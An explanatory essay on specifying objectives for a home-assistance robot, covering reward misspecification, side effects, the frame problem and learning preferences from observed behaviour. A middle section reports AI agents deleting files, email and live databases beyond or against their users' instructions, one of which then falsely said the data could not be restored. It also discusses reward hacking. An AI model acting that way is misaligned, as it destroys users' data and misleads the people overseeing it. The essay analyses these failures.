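# Why people find it hard to specify objectives for a home-assistance robot, and whether watching their behaviour works better

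## What it means to give a household robot an objective

A home-assistance robot does physical chores in somebody's house, such as clearing tables, cleaning floors and carrying things between rooms. Like any machine that chooses its own actions, it needs an objective, meaning whatever it works towards, however people supply it. People traditionally supply one by giving a specification, which is an explicit statement in the form of a command, goal, rule or formula. Some researchers doubt that people can write complete and correct specifications, even for a job as ordinary as tidying up, and propose that the robot should work out what people want from their behaviour.

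Suppose that at six o'clock an owner tells such a robot to tidy the living room before guests arrive at seven. There is a vase on the table. A baby is asleep next door. Papers lie on the sofa and the floor, and some of them may be rubbish. The owner has named one job and one deadline, but a good deal else matters:

- noise, since a vacuum cleaner can wake the baby through the wall
- breakage, of the vase above all
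- the fate of the papers: a pizza leaflet can go, a tax letter cannot, and a child's drawing could be either
- privacy, if the robot stacks the papers neatly where guests can read a medical letter
- where things end up, because the owner will want the car keys tomorrow
- the state of the room at seven exactly, when a half-finished job with the cushions on the floor may look worse than the original mess
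- wet floors
- the smell of cleaning products in a room where people are about to eat
- keeping out of the way of an owner who is cooking
- enough battery left to clear up after dinner

Each item is a consideration, one thing that matters in the task (robotics papers usually say "feature"). An owner who read the list would probably agree with most of these considerations, but would probably never think to tell a robot about them.

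### From a command to a formula

The owner's sentence is a command, an instruction in everyday language. In *Designing Agents*, a section of their 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, David Poole and Alan Mackworth note that tasks are usually given in this informal way. A goal is stricter, because it is a condition that either holds or does not. Another section, *Agent Design Space*, separates conditions that must hold at the end (no toys on the floor at seven) from conditions that must hold throughout (the vase in one piece). Some chores are hard to express as goals because a robot can complete them only to some degree. One of the textbook's examples is cleaning up a laboratory and putting everything where it belongs.

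A reward function copes with degrees. It is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and the machine tries to make the total as large as it can. Where designers settle preferences in advance, the commonest recipe, according to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a weighted sum. The designer gives each consideration a weight, a number for how much it counts against the others, and adds up the results. Here are some invented figures for the living-room floor:

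| Plan | Dirt removed | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 10 | 6 |
| Hand brush | 7 | 1 |
| Leave the floor alone | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's score is dirt removed minus *w* times noise, the vacuum cleaner earns 10 − 6*w* and the brush earns 7 − *w*. The robot therefore picks the vacuum cleaner when *w* is below 0.6 and the brush when it is above. If the owner sets *w* to 0.5 instead of 0.7, the robot vacuums and the noise makes the baby cry. People have little everyday experience that would help them choose between those two numbers.

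A priority determines which consideration gives way when two conflict, and by how much. Weights set how much extra noise is acceptable for a given reduction in dirt, so removing enough dirt can always justify some noise. A ranking allows no such trade. If quiet comes strictly first and cleanliness only breaks ties, the best plan in the table is to leave the floor alone, because that is the quietest option. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes a way around this, in which the user also gives each consideration, except the last in the ranking, a level beyond which further improvement no longer matters. With that level set at 2 units of noise, the brush counts as no noisier than doing nothing, so the robot chooses the brush because it leaves the floor cleaner.

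A hard constraint is a limit that the robot may not cross, whatever it would gain elsewhere. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2008), in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization*, use a university timetable to distinguish constraints from preferences. The rule that no teacher can take two classes at once is a constraint, while a teacher's wish to have Fridays free is a preference. They warn that anyone who writes every wish as a constraint can easily end up with no solution. For example, an owner who forbids noise above 2 units and requires the robot to remove at least 8 units of dirt rules out all three plans in the table.

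An instruction or objective is underspecified if several different behaviours satisfy it equally well. A robot told to tidy a room can sort the papers, stack them or throw them all away, but the owner cares which it does. Poole and Mackworth argue in *Designing Agents* that people leave much of a task open when they give it, but a machine cannot fill the gaps arbitrarily. Their example is a robot that has to take all the trash to the garbage can. If it cannot tell trash from belongings, the only way to guarantee success may be to take everything.

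An objective is misspecified if its best solution is not the behaviour its author wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a slightly broader definition for reward functions, which it counts as misspecified whenever they rank outcomes differently from the true reward. The same oversight can leave an objective underspecified or misspecified, depending on its form. If the owner forgets to mention noise in a command, the brush and the vacuum cleaner both remain acceptable, and the robot might happen to pick the brush. But leaving noise out of a weighted sum gives it a weight of zero, which makes the vacuum cleaner strictly the best choice.

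Besides choosing the wrong weights, a designer can misspecify an objective in two other ways described in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), and both have household counterparts. The designer may measure a consideration by the wrong thing. If tidiness means few visible objects, for example, the robot can score well by pushing everything behind the sofa. The designer may also measure over too small an area, such as by counting noise in the living room but not in the baby's room. The researchers built nine faulty reward functions for four simulated settings, including motorway traffic and insulin dosing, and trained machines on each. Five of the nine led to behaviour that scored badly on the true reward. The other four did not, so a misspecified reward is not always harmful. Because the researchers introduced the faults deliberately, the count doesn't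 show how often people make such mistakes on their own.

### Narrow and still complex

The tidying robot does only a few kinds of chore in one home, but its objective can still be complex. *Agent Design Space* lists ten separate dimensions along which a machine's design can be more or less complex. One is preference, which ranges from single goals to trade-offs among many outcomes. A factory robot that paints the same car parts all day also has a narrow job, but it has few preferences to serve, whereas the tidying robot's owner cares about many things at once.

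Specialised decisions commonly involve many objectives. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, cite an analysis of military purchasing with about seventeen objectives for buying a single tank. They also give the everyday example of a trip across town, where time, cost, comfort and reliability conflict, and remark that people often cannot put their preferences into one formula.

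Ten considerations can conflict in 45 different pairs. A weighted sum settles all 45 with only nine ratios, but those ratios often change with the circumstances. Noise matters a great deal while the baby sleeps and much less once it is awake. A wet floor is harmless at six but a nuisance at ten to seven. Rossi and colleagues call such preferences conditional, and give the example of a diner who prefers white wine if the main dish is fish. Two yes-or-no circumstances make four situations, so the owner might need up to 36 ratios, nine for each.

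Working in a single home does help in one respect. The robot deals with the same owner, rooms and objects every day, so a mistake the owner can correct need not happen again. This helps whether the owner corrects a written rule or the robot learns from what it sees.

### Three claims about what people cannot specify

The argument that people cannot specify objectives often runs together three claims, and they call for different remedies.

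One reason objectives are hard to specify is that people leave things out. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) built a software assistant on the principle that a request is a clue to what a person wants, not a complete and correct statement of it. Their example was a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), which doesn't specify which Mitchell, which documents, how to send them, or what to do if the memos are confidential or Mitchell is out of town. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, told Quanta Magazine that people in the street will answer "collision avoidance" if asked what they want from a self-driving car, though they have many other preferences about how it drives. People may leave out things they know, as the sender does in not saying which Mitchell. A question, a checklist or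 common sense can fill such gaps.

A more fundamental claim is that people cannot say how much each thing counts. An owner would have to decide, for example, how much tidying justifies a one-in-twenty chance of waking the baby. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that weighing hypothetical trade-offs like this can be much harder than choosing from a set of actual alternatives. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that people may be unable to express their preferences completely, or may lack adequate conscious access to them. A robot could still learn from an owner who cannot state a number but chooses consistently when shown the options. A third, worse possibility is that the owner has no settled trade-off. If their choices follow no stable pattern, watching them for longer will not create one.

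People may also know what result they want but choose the wrong words or numbers to express it. Designers usually set weights by trial, running the machine and adjusting the numbers after seeing what it does. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process, because designers try only some of the possible formulas and stop at the first acceptable result, which may be far from the best one. They add that behaviour may not change in proportion to a weight, so doubling the weight on a power system's output may not double its average output. They also compare two studies of a machine that learned to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly. The first combined both aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining them and found better behaviour. The first study missed this improvement even though it had expert designers and only two aims to balance,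 and the difficulty was more in foreseeing what a formula would do than in knowing what a good clutch is like.

A subtler mistake in expressing an objective is to reward a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a machine can reach a very valuable end, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can do so again. If the designer attaches even a small reward to an intermediate state, the machine can earn a higher average reward by staying in that state forever. In a similar household case, an owner who wants clean floors might add a few points for every minute the battery is full, because cleaning takes a charged battery, and the robot would then stay on its charger instead of cleaning.

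A bad specification alone rarely shows which of the three things went wrong. An owner who sets the weight on noise to zero may have forgotten about the baby, not known what number to put, or thought zero meant that no noise was allowed.

### Wiener's warning and Russell's proposal

The worry is much older than household robots. In a 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. He also imagined a bottle factory that maximizes output until unsaleable stock bankrupts its owner. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine must first make certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it.

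Wiener limited this warning to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before the action is complete. Much of what a tidying robot does doesn't meet that condition, since an owner can tell it to stop and can take the cushions back out of the cupboard. The warning applies fully to shredding a tax letter or breaking a vase, and to nearly everything the robot does while the owner is out.

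Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that anyone can follow Wiener's advice to make sure of the purpose. According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks it is impossible to include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function, or even to know what the right ones are. In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behaviour a reward function that would explain it. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* made this kind of learning part of a general approach with three principles: the machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them should ultimately come from human behaviour.

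The uncertainty is meant to give the robot a reason to consult people. Quanta Magazine describes a model in which a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. The robot estimates that the room's value to her is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth +10 on average. Asking first is worth +18, because Harriet accepts in the 60 per cent of cases where the room is good for her, gaining 30 on average, and declines in the rest. A robot that was already certain of +10 would gain nothing by asking. The same reasoning favours setting a paper aside for the owner, rather than throwing it away, when the robot is unsure whether it is wanted.

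The sum assumes that Harriet judges correctly and that answering the question is no trouble to her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) relaxes the first assumption. If the person sometimes errs, the robot must still be uncertain to go on accepting supervision, though the result does not show that uncertainty is enough. The second assumption fails when, for example, an owner with guests due in an hour doesn't want to be asked about leaflets. Etzioni and Weld had already required their assistant to weigh the nuisance of pestering its user against the effort of finding things out for itself.

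Some objections apply to Russell's proposal as a whole. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that nobody has safe control of a machine that does not know how it should do its job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning and related methods assume that a reward or utility function is a good model of what people want. Russell himself acknowledges that human behaviour is so far from rational that the preferences behind it may be very hard to reconstruct, and that preferences change. Observation can also leave gaps, since an owner who always walks carefully around the vase may never show the robot clearly how much it is worth. How much anyone can recover from behaviour is partly a mathematical question, but for a household the case for Russell's approach depends on two empirical questions: how badly people do when they specify an objective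 explicitly, and whether a machine that observes them does any better.

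## Reported cases of software that misread a command

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two hypothetical examples of machines that do damage while carrying out an order. In the first, a person tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. In the second, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Both machines achieve the stated goal. The damage is a side effect, a change that the goal does not mention.

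To fix this, they added two kinds of condition that apply to every order. If something protected by *dont-disturb* is true when the order arrives, it must still be true after every step the machine takes. *Restore* is weaker, because the machine may disturb these things while it works, as long as it has put them back by the end. For the tidying robot, dont-disturb would cover the vase being in one piece, and restore would cover the cushions being on the sofa.

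Dont-disturb overrides a direct order, so an agent that can free disk space only by destroying protected documents should refuse. A direct order overrides restore, so a robot that has to leave a drawer open to do its job should leave it open. In the disk example, the protected condition is that every document still exists or has a copy on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the agent checks whether the deletion would break that condition. If so, it can drop the deletion or copy the document to tape first.

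Both conditions start from the world as it is, so the robot doesn't have to mend a vase that somebody has already cracked. Dont-disturb conditions also can't contradict one another, because a robot that does nothing satisfies all of them. This avoids part of the problem Rossi and colleagues described, in which too many constraints leave no solution. An order can still conflict with the conditions.

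Writing the list is harder, because the agent protects documents only if somebody has thought to mention them. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings and is the only thing changing them, which is never true in a house with a toddler. They also did not resolve how to handle trade-offs. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, for example, but they had no easy way to tell the agent how many to break.

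Since then people have reported many real cases, in homes and in offices. In some, the machine misheard the words. In others, it took them too literally, went further than the person meant, or lost or overrode an instruction that should have stayed in force. Only some of these cases involve a command with something missing, though they are often told as if they all had the same moral.

### Misheard words

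In May 2018 an Amazon Echo speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, though the couple had not asked it to do anything. According to an Amazon statement printed in Fortune (2018), the speaker was activated by a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then interpreted part of the conversation as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who the message was for, and matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* adds that the speaker then asked the couple to confirm the name and interpreted something else they were saying as "right".

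The speaker asked two questions and misheard both answers. Russell's proposal relies on a robot consulting people when it is unsure, but this offers little protection if the robot can detect an answer that nobody gave.

In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue describes a milder case from his testing of Alexa+, the version of Amazon's assistant that uses language models. He asked for a plumber, pretending that sewage was coming out of his kitchen tap. The screen showed four possible answers for when he needed help, including "ASAP". He said "ASAP", and the assistant replied that it was Alexa, not Shaq. Pogue guessed that it had heard "Hey Shaq", and pointed out that the software could have listened only for the four answers on the screen. His command was complete, and better wording would not obviously have helped.

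### Words taken literally

Google's current home assistant, Gemini for Home, also runs on language models. When some users told it to "turn off the kitchen", it switched off every smart device in the room. Most people who say this want only the lights off and would be annoyed if it also turned off a coffee machine or a speaker. After complaints, Google changed the command to affect only lights, as Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* reported.

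Release notes from Google describe the opposite error. When somebody said "turn on the lights", the assistant could fail to turn on a lamp that its owner had named "Table Glow", because the name did not contain the word "light". The assistant now checks the manufacturer's data to identify the type of device. Android Authority (2026) listed a related change from March 2026, which limits "turn off all lights" to the home the speaker is in. Taken literally, the command would also apply to the lights in an owner's holiday flat.

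Google could correct these errors centrally because nearly everyone means the same thing by the words, but it still had to guess at that meaning. Someone who says "turn off the kitchen" on the way out of the house may want everything off, and for that person the new rule is wrong.

### Commands carried further than the person meant

"Turn off the lights" is underspecified because it names no room. Gemini for Home sometimes responded by turning off far too many lights. Thurrott described an update meant to limit the command to the room where the person is, which the assistant could work out from the position of the smart speaker that picked up the command.

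A more serious case came in November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked the AI model Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude had not told it to keep the notes, and no reasonable person would think to. The case closely resembles the document deletion that Weld and Etzioni had imagined 32 years earlier, and a dont-disturb condition on files without a backup would have covered it. It is less clear that the model misjudged the scope of the request, because a slip while renumbering could have had the same result. The agent blamed its own carelessness when it apologised, but that doesn't settle the question.

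Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, a service that keeps copies online. Weld and Etzioni thought cleaning up would often be easy in software and in kitchens, because most actions there are reversible. But deletion is reversible only if a copy exists, and when a robot shreds a child's drawing, there is no copy to restore. Speed makes this worse. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds, which comes close to Wiener's condition that nobody has time to step in.

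### Standing instructions lost or overridden

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her real inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She lost hundreds of emails and had to run to her computer to stop the agent because she couldn't do so from her phone.

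Yue thought her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She was not certain that this was the full explanation. She had previously removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence against the compaction explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

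In the same incident, OpenClaw also interpreted a command too literally. It apparently abandons its task when a user types "stop", but PC Gamer noted that Yue first tried "do not do that", which a person would have understood as the same order.

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered himself. It also attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results, but its mistake about recovery makes this explanation poor evidence of the cause.

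Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it should never be possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its system for undoing changes and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. It did not advise customers to phrase their instructions more carefully. After its own failure, Yue's agent saved her instruction to its memory as a hard rule. A model may still fail to follow a written rule, but an agent can't delete a live database it has no access to. Locking the tax letters in a drawer would protect them from a household robot in the same way.

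Yue and Lemkin had both foreseen the danger and forbidden it in plain words, and their commands left out nothing important. Their cases are good evidence that a written limit can fail in use, but they don't support the claim that people cannot specify what they want.

### Whether language models have made literal misreading obsolete

A reader could reasonably object that these are early problems, or left over from an older technology. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, describes the earlier voice assistants as template matchers, which spotted a keyword such as "play" and expected one to three particular words after it. Language models accept almost any phrasing. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* tells customers that if they say "It's dark in this room", the assistant will adjust the lights, even though the remark isn't literally a request. Consumer Reports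 (2025) found Alexa+ much better at understanding people than its predecessor. By June 2026 Google (2026) was inviting users to ask for all the ingredients of pad thai except the peanuts.

The remaining literal errors often look like faults in one product. When Pogue told Alexa+ that a car wash was 50 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive, it advised him to walk, which would have left his car at home. He reported that Siri, Claude and ChatGPT all answered correctly. The objection is largely right about such mistakes. Language models have a great deal of common knowledge about things like car washes and kitchens, and they can use it to fill in what the speaker left out.

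Software can understand a request and still fail to carry it out. In December 2025 Jennifer Pattison Tuohy wrote in The Verge that Alexa+ could act on "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" but could not reliably run the routine that made her coffee. In her article *How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, which Digitpatrox reposted, Riedl gives two reasons. Language models are partly random, so the same request can produce different responses on different days. They also have to write an exact instruction for each device, whereas the older software only had to recognise a keyword.

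Complaints about simple tasks have continued. In November 2026 Martin Thalberg, who had used Alexa for years for lights, timers and shopping lists, wrote on the German site mobiFlip that he had switched off the new version after a week because it had spoiled what used to work (*Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, 2026). Google's 2026 release notes include fixes for mix-ups between morning and evening alarms, and for incorrect messages that the assistant could not control lights. In most of these cases the command contained all the information the software needed. More reliable engineering should reduce such errors, as it should reduce mishearing. Droid Life reported that an update had made Google's assistant better at avoiding accidental activation and filtering out background speech.

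Better language understanding helps much less when the missing information is specific to the household. Google suggests telling its assistant to make the living room "a little warmer" or to turn the music up "a smidge". A language model can work out that both phrases mean a small increase, but it cannot tell from the words alone whether this owner means half a degree or two. Similarly, a robot can recognise a child's drawing without knowing whether this family would keep it. In tests on household tasks, some models have also followed an instruction but missed the person's preference.

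Google has dealt with some of these gaps by letting people supply the missing information once. Someone can save the fact that the nanny's name is Alice, and the assistant can then search camera footage for Alice when asked whether the nanny has arrived. No amount of general intelligence would have produced the name, but learning it did not take months of observation either, because the owner could simply say it. Watching people is a more attractive way to fill a gap when they would find the information hard to put into words, such as how much a smidge is.

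Baude's case counts against the objection, because the information he left out was common knowledge. Any assistant should expect a professor to want the lecture notes kept. A model that can state this when asked may still fail to act on it partway through a task. Agents can also now access files, email and databases that older voice assistants could not, so although literal misreading has probably become rarer per command, a single error can do more harm at worst.

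### How far case reports can be trusted

A well-documented case shows that a failure can happen, and sometimes how. Amazon's account of the Echo incident traces the error word by word, which makes it more useful than a general warning about smart speakers. Most reports give much less detail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 361* lists only one report of the Echo case. Several outlets covered it, but they relied on one family's interview with a local television station and one company statement. Yue's case spread even more widely from her own posts.

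Later accounts of an incident can also give a different cause. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes an agent that ignored Yue's commands, but Yue thought it had lost her instruction. If she was right, the remedy is to store rules where compaction can't remove them. That wouldn't help with an agent that has the rule and breaks it.

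Outward behaviour can be just as misleading. When Pogue asked for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck, Alexa+ played other jazz recordings and said it had corrected the mistake. He spent hours troubleshooting what looked like a misunderstanding before he found that the assistant was wrongly treating his Spotify account as a free one, which cannot play songs on request.

Case reports can't show how often software misreads commands, because people rarely report the commands that worked. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but without the number of tasks that agents completed safely, we can't tell whether such damage is common or very rare. Pogue did count his attempts, and Alexa+ got about half of 135 tasks right. However, many of the tasks came from Amazon's own list of suggestions, and some failed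 because of faulty accounts or missing features rather than misread commands. Amazon replied that his experience was unlike most customers', but gave no figure.

Controlled tests give better evidence because they can measure how often agents fail. In October 2026 researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of thousands of test runs, according to SmarterArticles. That rate holds for those tasks, but it measures overstepping, which can happen even when the command is clear, and it is of little use in predicting how a robot would clear a table.

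A case report also cannot show that a machine that learned by watching would have done better. Such a machine might have learned that Baude never deletes his lecture notes, but it might equally have learned that Yue deletes a lot of email, and started deleting hers sooner. The Echo incident suggests a further difficulty, since a robot that treats everything it sees and hears at home as evidence of what people want has more opportunities to mishear. Commands also dominate the public record of failures partly because nearly everyone uses them to control these products. Comparing the two methods would require giving the same household job to a robot with written instructions and to one that had watched the owner, then counting the mistakes of both.

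## Formal arguments that a written objective will leave something out

A case report cannot show whether a more careful owner would have left nothing out, but several arguments from logic, economics and the theory of reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward) suggest that care cannot prevent every omission. These arguments all describe simplified machines in simplified worlds, so how well they apply to a tidying robot depends on how closely a home resembles those worlds.

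### The frame problem

In 1969, researchers who wanted computers to reason about actions found they had to write down what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

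Extra rules stating what an action doesn't change solve this, but nearly every action needs one for nearly every property. A robot with 20 actions, in a house described by 500 properties, would need almost 10,000 such rules. Logicians have largely solved this technical problem by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

A wider problem is that the default has exceptions nobody can list in advance. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, a spoon resting in the cup moves too. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot to work out all the consequences of its actions, and its bomb goes off just after it has proved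 that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing the thousands it should ignore when its bomb explodes.

The logicians' default is a prediction that things will stay the same, whereas the owner wants the robot to keep them the same. A robot could predict perfectly that its elbow will knock over the vase and still go ahead if nothing in its objective counts against broken vases, so better prediction does not shorten the list of things the owner has to mention.

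That list has no end. The owner wants the vase unbroken, unchipped, upright, full of water and out of the toddler's reach, and tomorrow there may be a new lamp next to it. Even "change nothing else" depends on what counts as a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined any particle as a "fridgeon" while his fridge is switched on. By that definition, turning off the fridge changes an astronomical number of particles. Nobody would want a robot to prevent that change, so someone has to choose which properties it should protect.

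### Penalties for side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) applies this worry to a cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but there may be many other things the robot could damage, such as a wall or an electrical socket it could short-circuit. Like the weighted sum that left out noise, an objective that covers one part of a large environment gives everything else a weight of zero, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh serious damage.

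The researchers expected side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb surroundings that may already reflect what people want. This is especially plausible in a home, where residents have usually put things where they are for a reason. One possible remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings in general, so that nobody has to list every object it should leave alone.

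The simplest penalty measures how much the room has changed from its starting state. But it would also give the robot a reason to undo changes made by other people, for instance by straightening cushions that guests are using. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. However, doing nothing isn't always safe, as when a robot stops suddenly while carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the robot represents the room. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

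Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for having too much influence, which might discourage it from taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But under one existing measure of influence, the robot could reduce its penalty by destroying the vase, because it could then no longer break it later.

A narrower approach focuses on irreversible damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of this kind based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player who pushes a box into a corner cannot get it out. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two methods from earlier research. One penalises a machine for making situations unreachable, and the other uses the order in which events normally occur to teach it which actions are reversible. Either could protect a vase the owner never mentioned, since a broken vase doesn't become whole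 again.

Both methods would let the robot make the many household changes that are easy to undo. But the job includes some irreversible actions, such as throwing away the pizza leaflet. Other harms leave no physical trace. If a guest reads the medical letter, for example, putting it back in the drawer doesn't undo the harm.

A robot that doesn't know enough about its surroundings can cause side effects even when its objective matches its user's goals. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes this point and cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. Mentioning such messes in the objective won't help if the vacuum cleaner cannot recognise them.

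### What a broken vase costs

Even when the owner remembers the vase, the objective has to specify how much it matters. Suppose the robot has to carry some dishes past the vase. One trip takes 10 minutes, with a 2 per cent chance of breaking it, while separate trips take 16 minutes with no risk to it.

An objective that counts only minutes favours the single load. If the objective also counts a broken vase as *V* minutes, the expected total for the single load is 10 + 0.02*V* minutes, against 16 for the separate trips. The robot then makes separate trips only if *V* is more than 6 ÷ 0.02, or 300 minutes. Owners don't have such a figure ready. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) recall a similar remark by the computer scientist Michael Littman and others about how hard it is to put a value on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

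The figure is easier to judge over a longer period. Over fifty evenings, single loads would save 300 minutes and break one vase on average. Many owners could say immediately whether they would give up a particular vase to save a robot five hours of work. They don't need to know exactly how many minutes the vase is worth to them, only whether it is more or less than 300.

However, the dividing line differs between chores. It is 10 minutes for a shortcut that saves one minute at a 10 per cent risk, but 6,000 for one that saves six minutes at a 0.1 per cent risk. It also depends on the robot's estimate of the risk. If the robot estimates the risk of the single load at 1 per cent when it is really 2, it will put the line at 600 minutes instead of 300, and an owner who correctly sets the weight at 400 will still get the risky plan. How reliably people can report such weights is a question for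 psychology.

A hard constraint avoids the need to set a penalty for breakages. The owner, or more likely the manufacturer, could forbid any plan with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking something fragile, and the robot would then make separate trips. The limit has to be above zero, because even driving past a table carries some risk. Someone still has to choose the limit, but a manufacturer could set it once for many objects and chores.

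Giving the robot another option can also make the exact value assigned to the vase matter less. If the robot can safely put the vase in a cupboard in one minute and then carry everything at once, the safe plan takes 11 minutes. The robot will now choose a safe plan for any vase valued at more than 50 minutes.

The vase is only one consideration. Adding scuffed walls and dropped forks to the ten listed for the living room makes twelve. If their relative importance is fixed, this raises the number of relative weights from nine to eleven. If the importance of each can depend on any other, the objective must also cover 66 pairwise interactions (12 × 11 ÷ 2). For example, a wet floor matters more when the robot is carrying glasses across it. Allowing three considerations to interact at once adds another 220 combinations.

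These counts are upper limits. Most interactions in a living room are probably negligible, and a designer can leave them at zero. Noticing the few that matter is still difficult, and it takes experience of the house more than arithmetic.

### Optimising only part of what matters

Leaving a consideration out of the objective does harm only if the robot has a reason to affect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when it does in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, more of one means less of another. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score until it is as close as possible to the maximum.

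They first proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that does count, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a system that recommends online content, where the designer cares about four attributes but rewards only two. The squares of the four levels can add up to no more than 100, and the total value is simply the sum of the levels. The same formula can describe a house where the owner mentions clean floors and clear surfaces but forgets quiet and care with fragile things. The starting levels here are invented:

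| Stage | Floors | Surfaces | Quiet | Care | Robot's score | Value to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the owner | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete objective works well, because the floors and surfaces need attention and there is quiet to spare. By the third row, the owner has lost all the benefit. In the final step, the robot's score rises by about 0.1 points while the owner's falls by almost 2. The robot's score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the owner starts to lose out.

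This result arises because the goals share limited resources. If cleaning and quiet shared none, the robot could clean the floor perfectly without making any noise. In a real house with an hour until guests arrive, the robot can finish sooner by running the vacuum cleaner at full power, which makes more noise.

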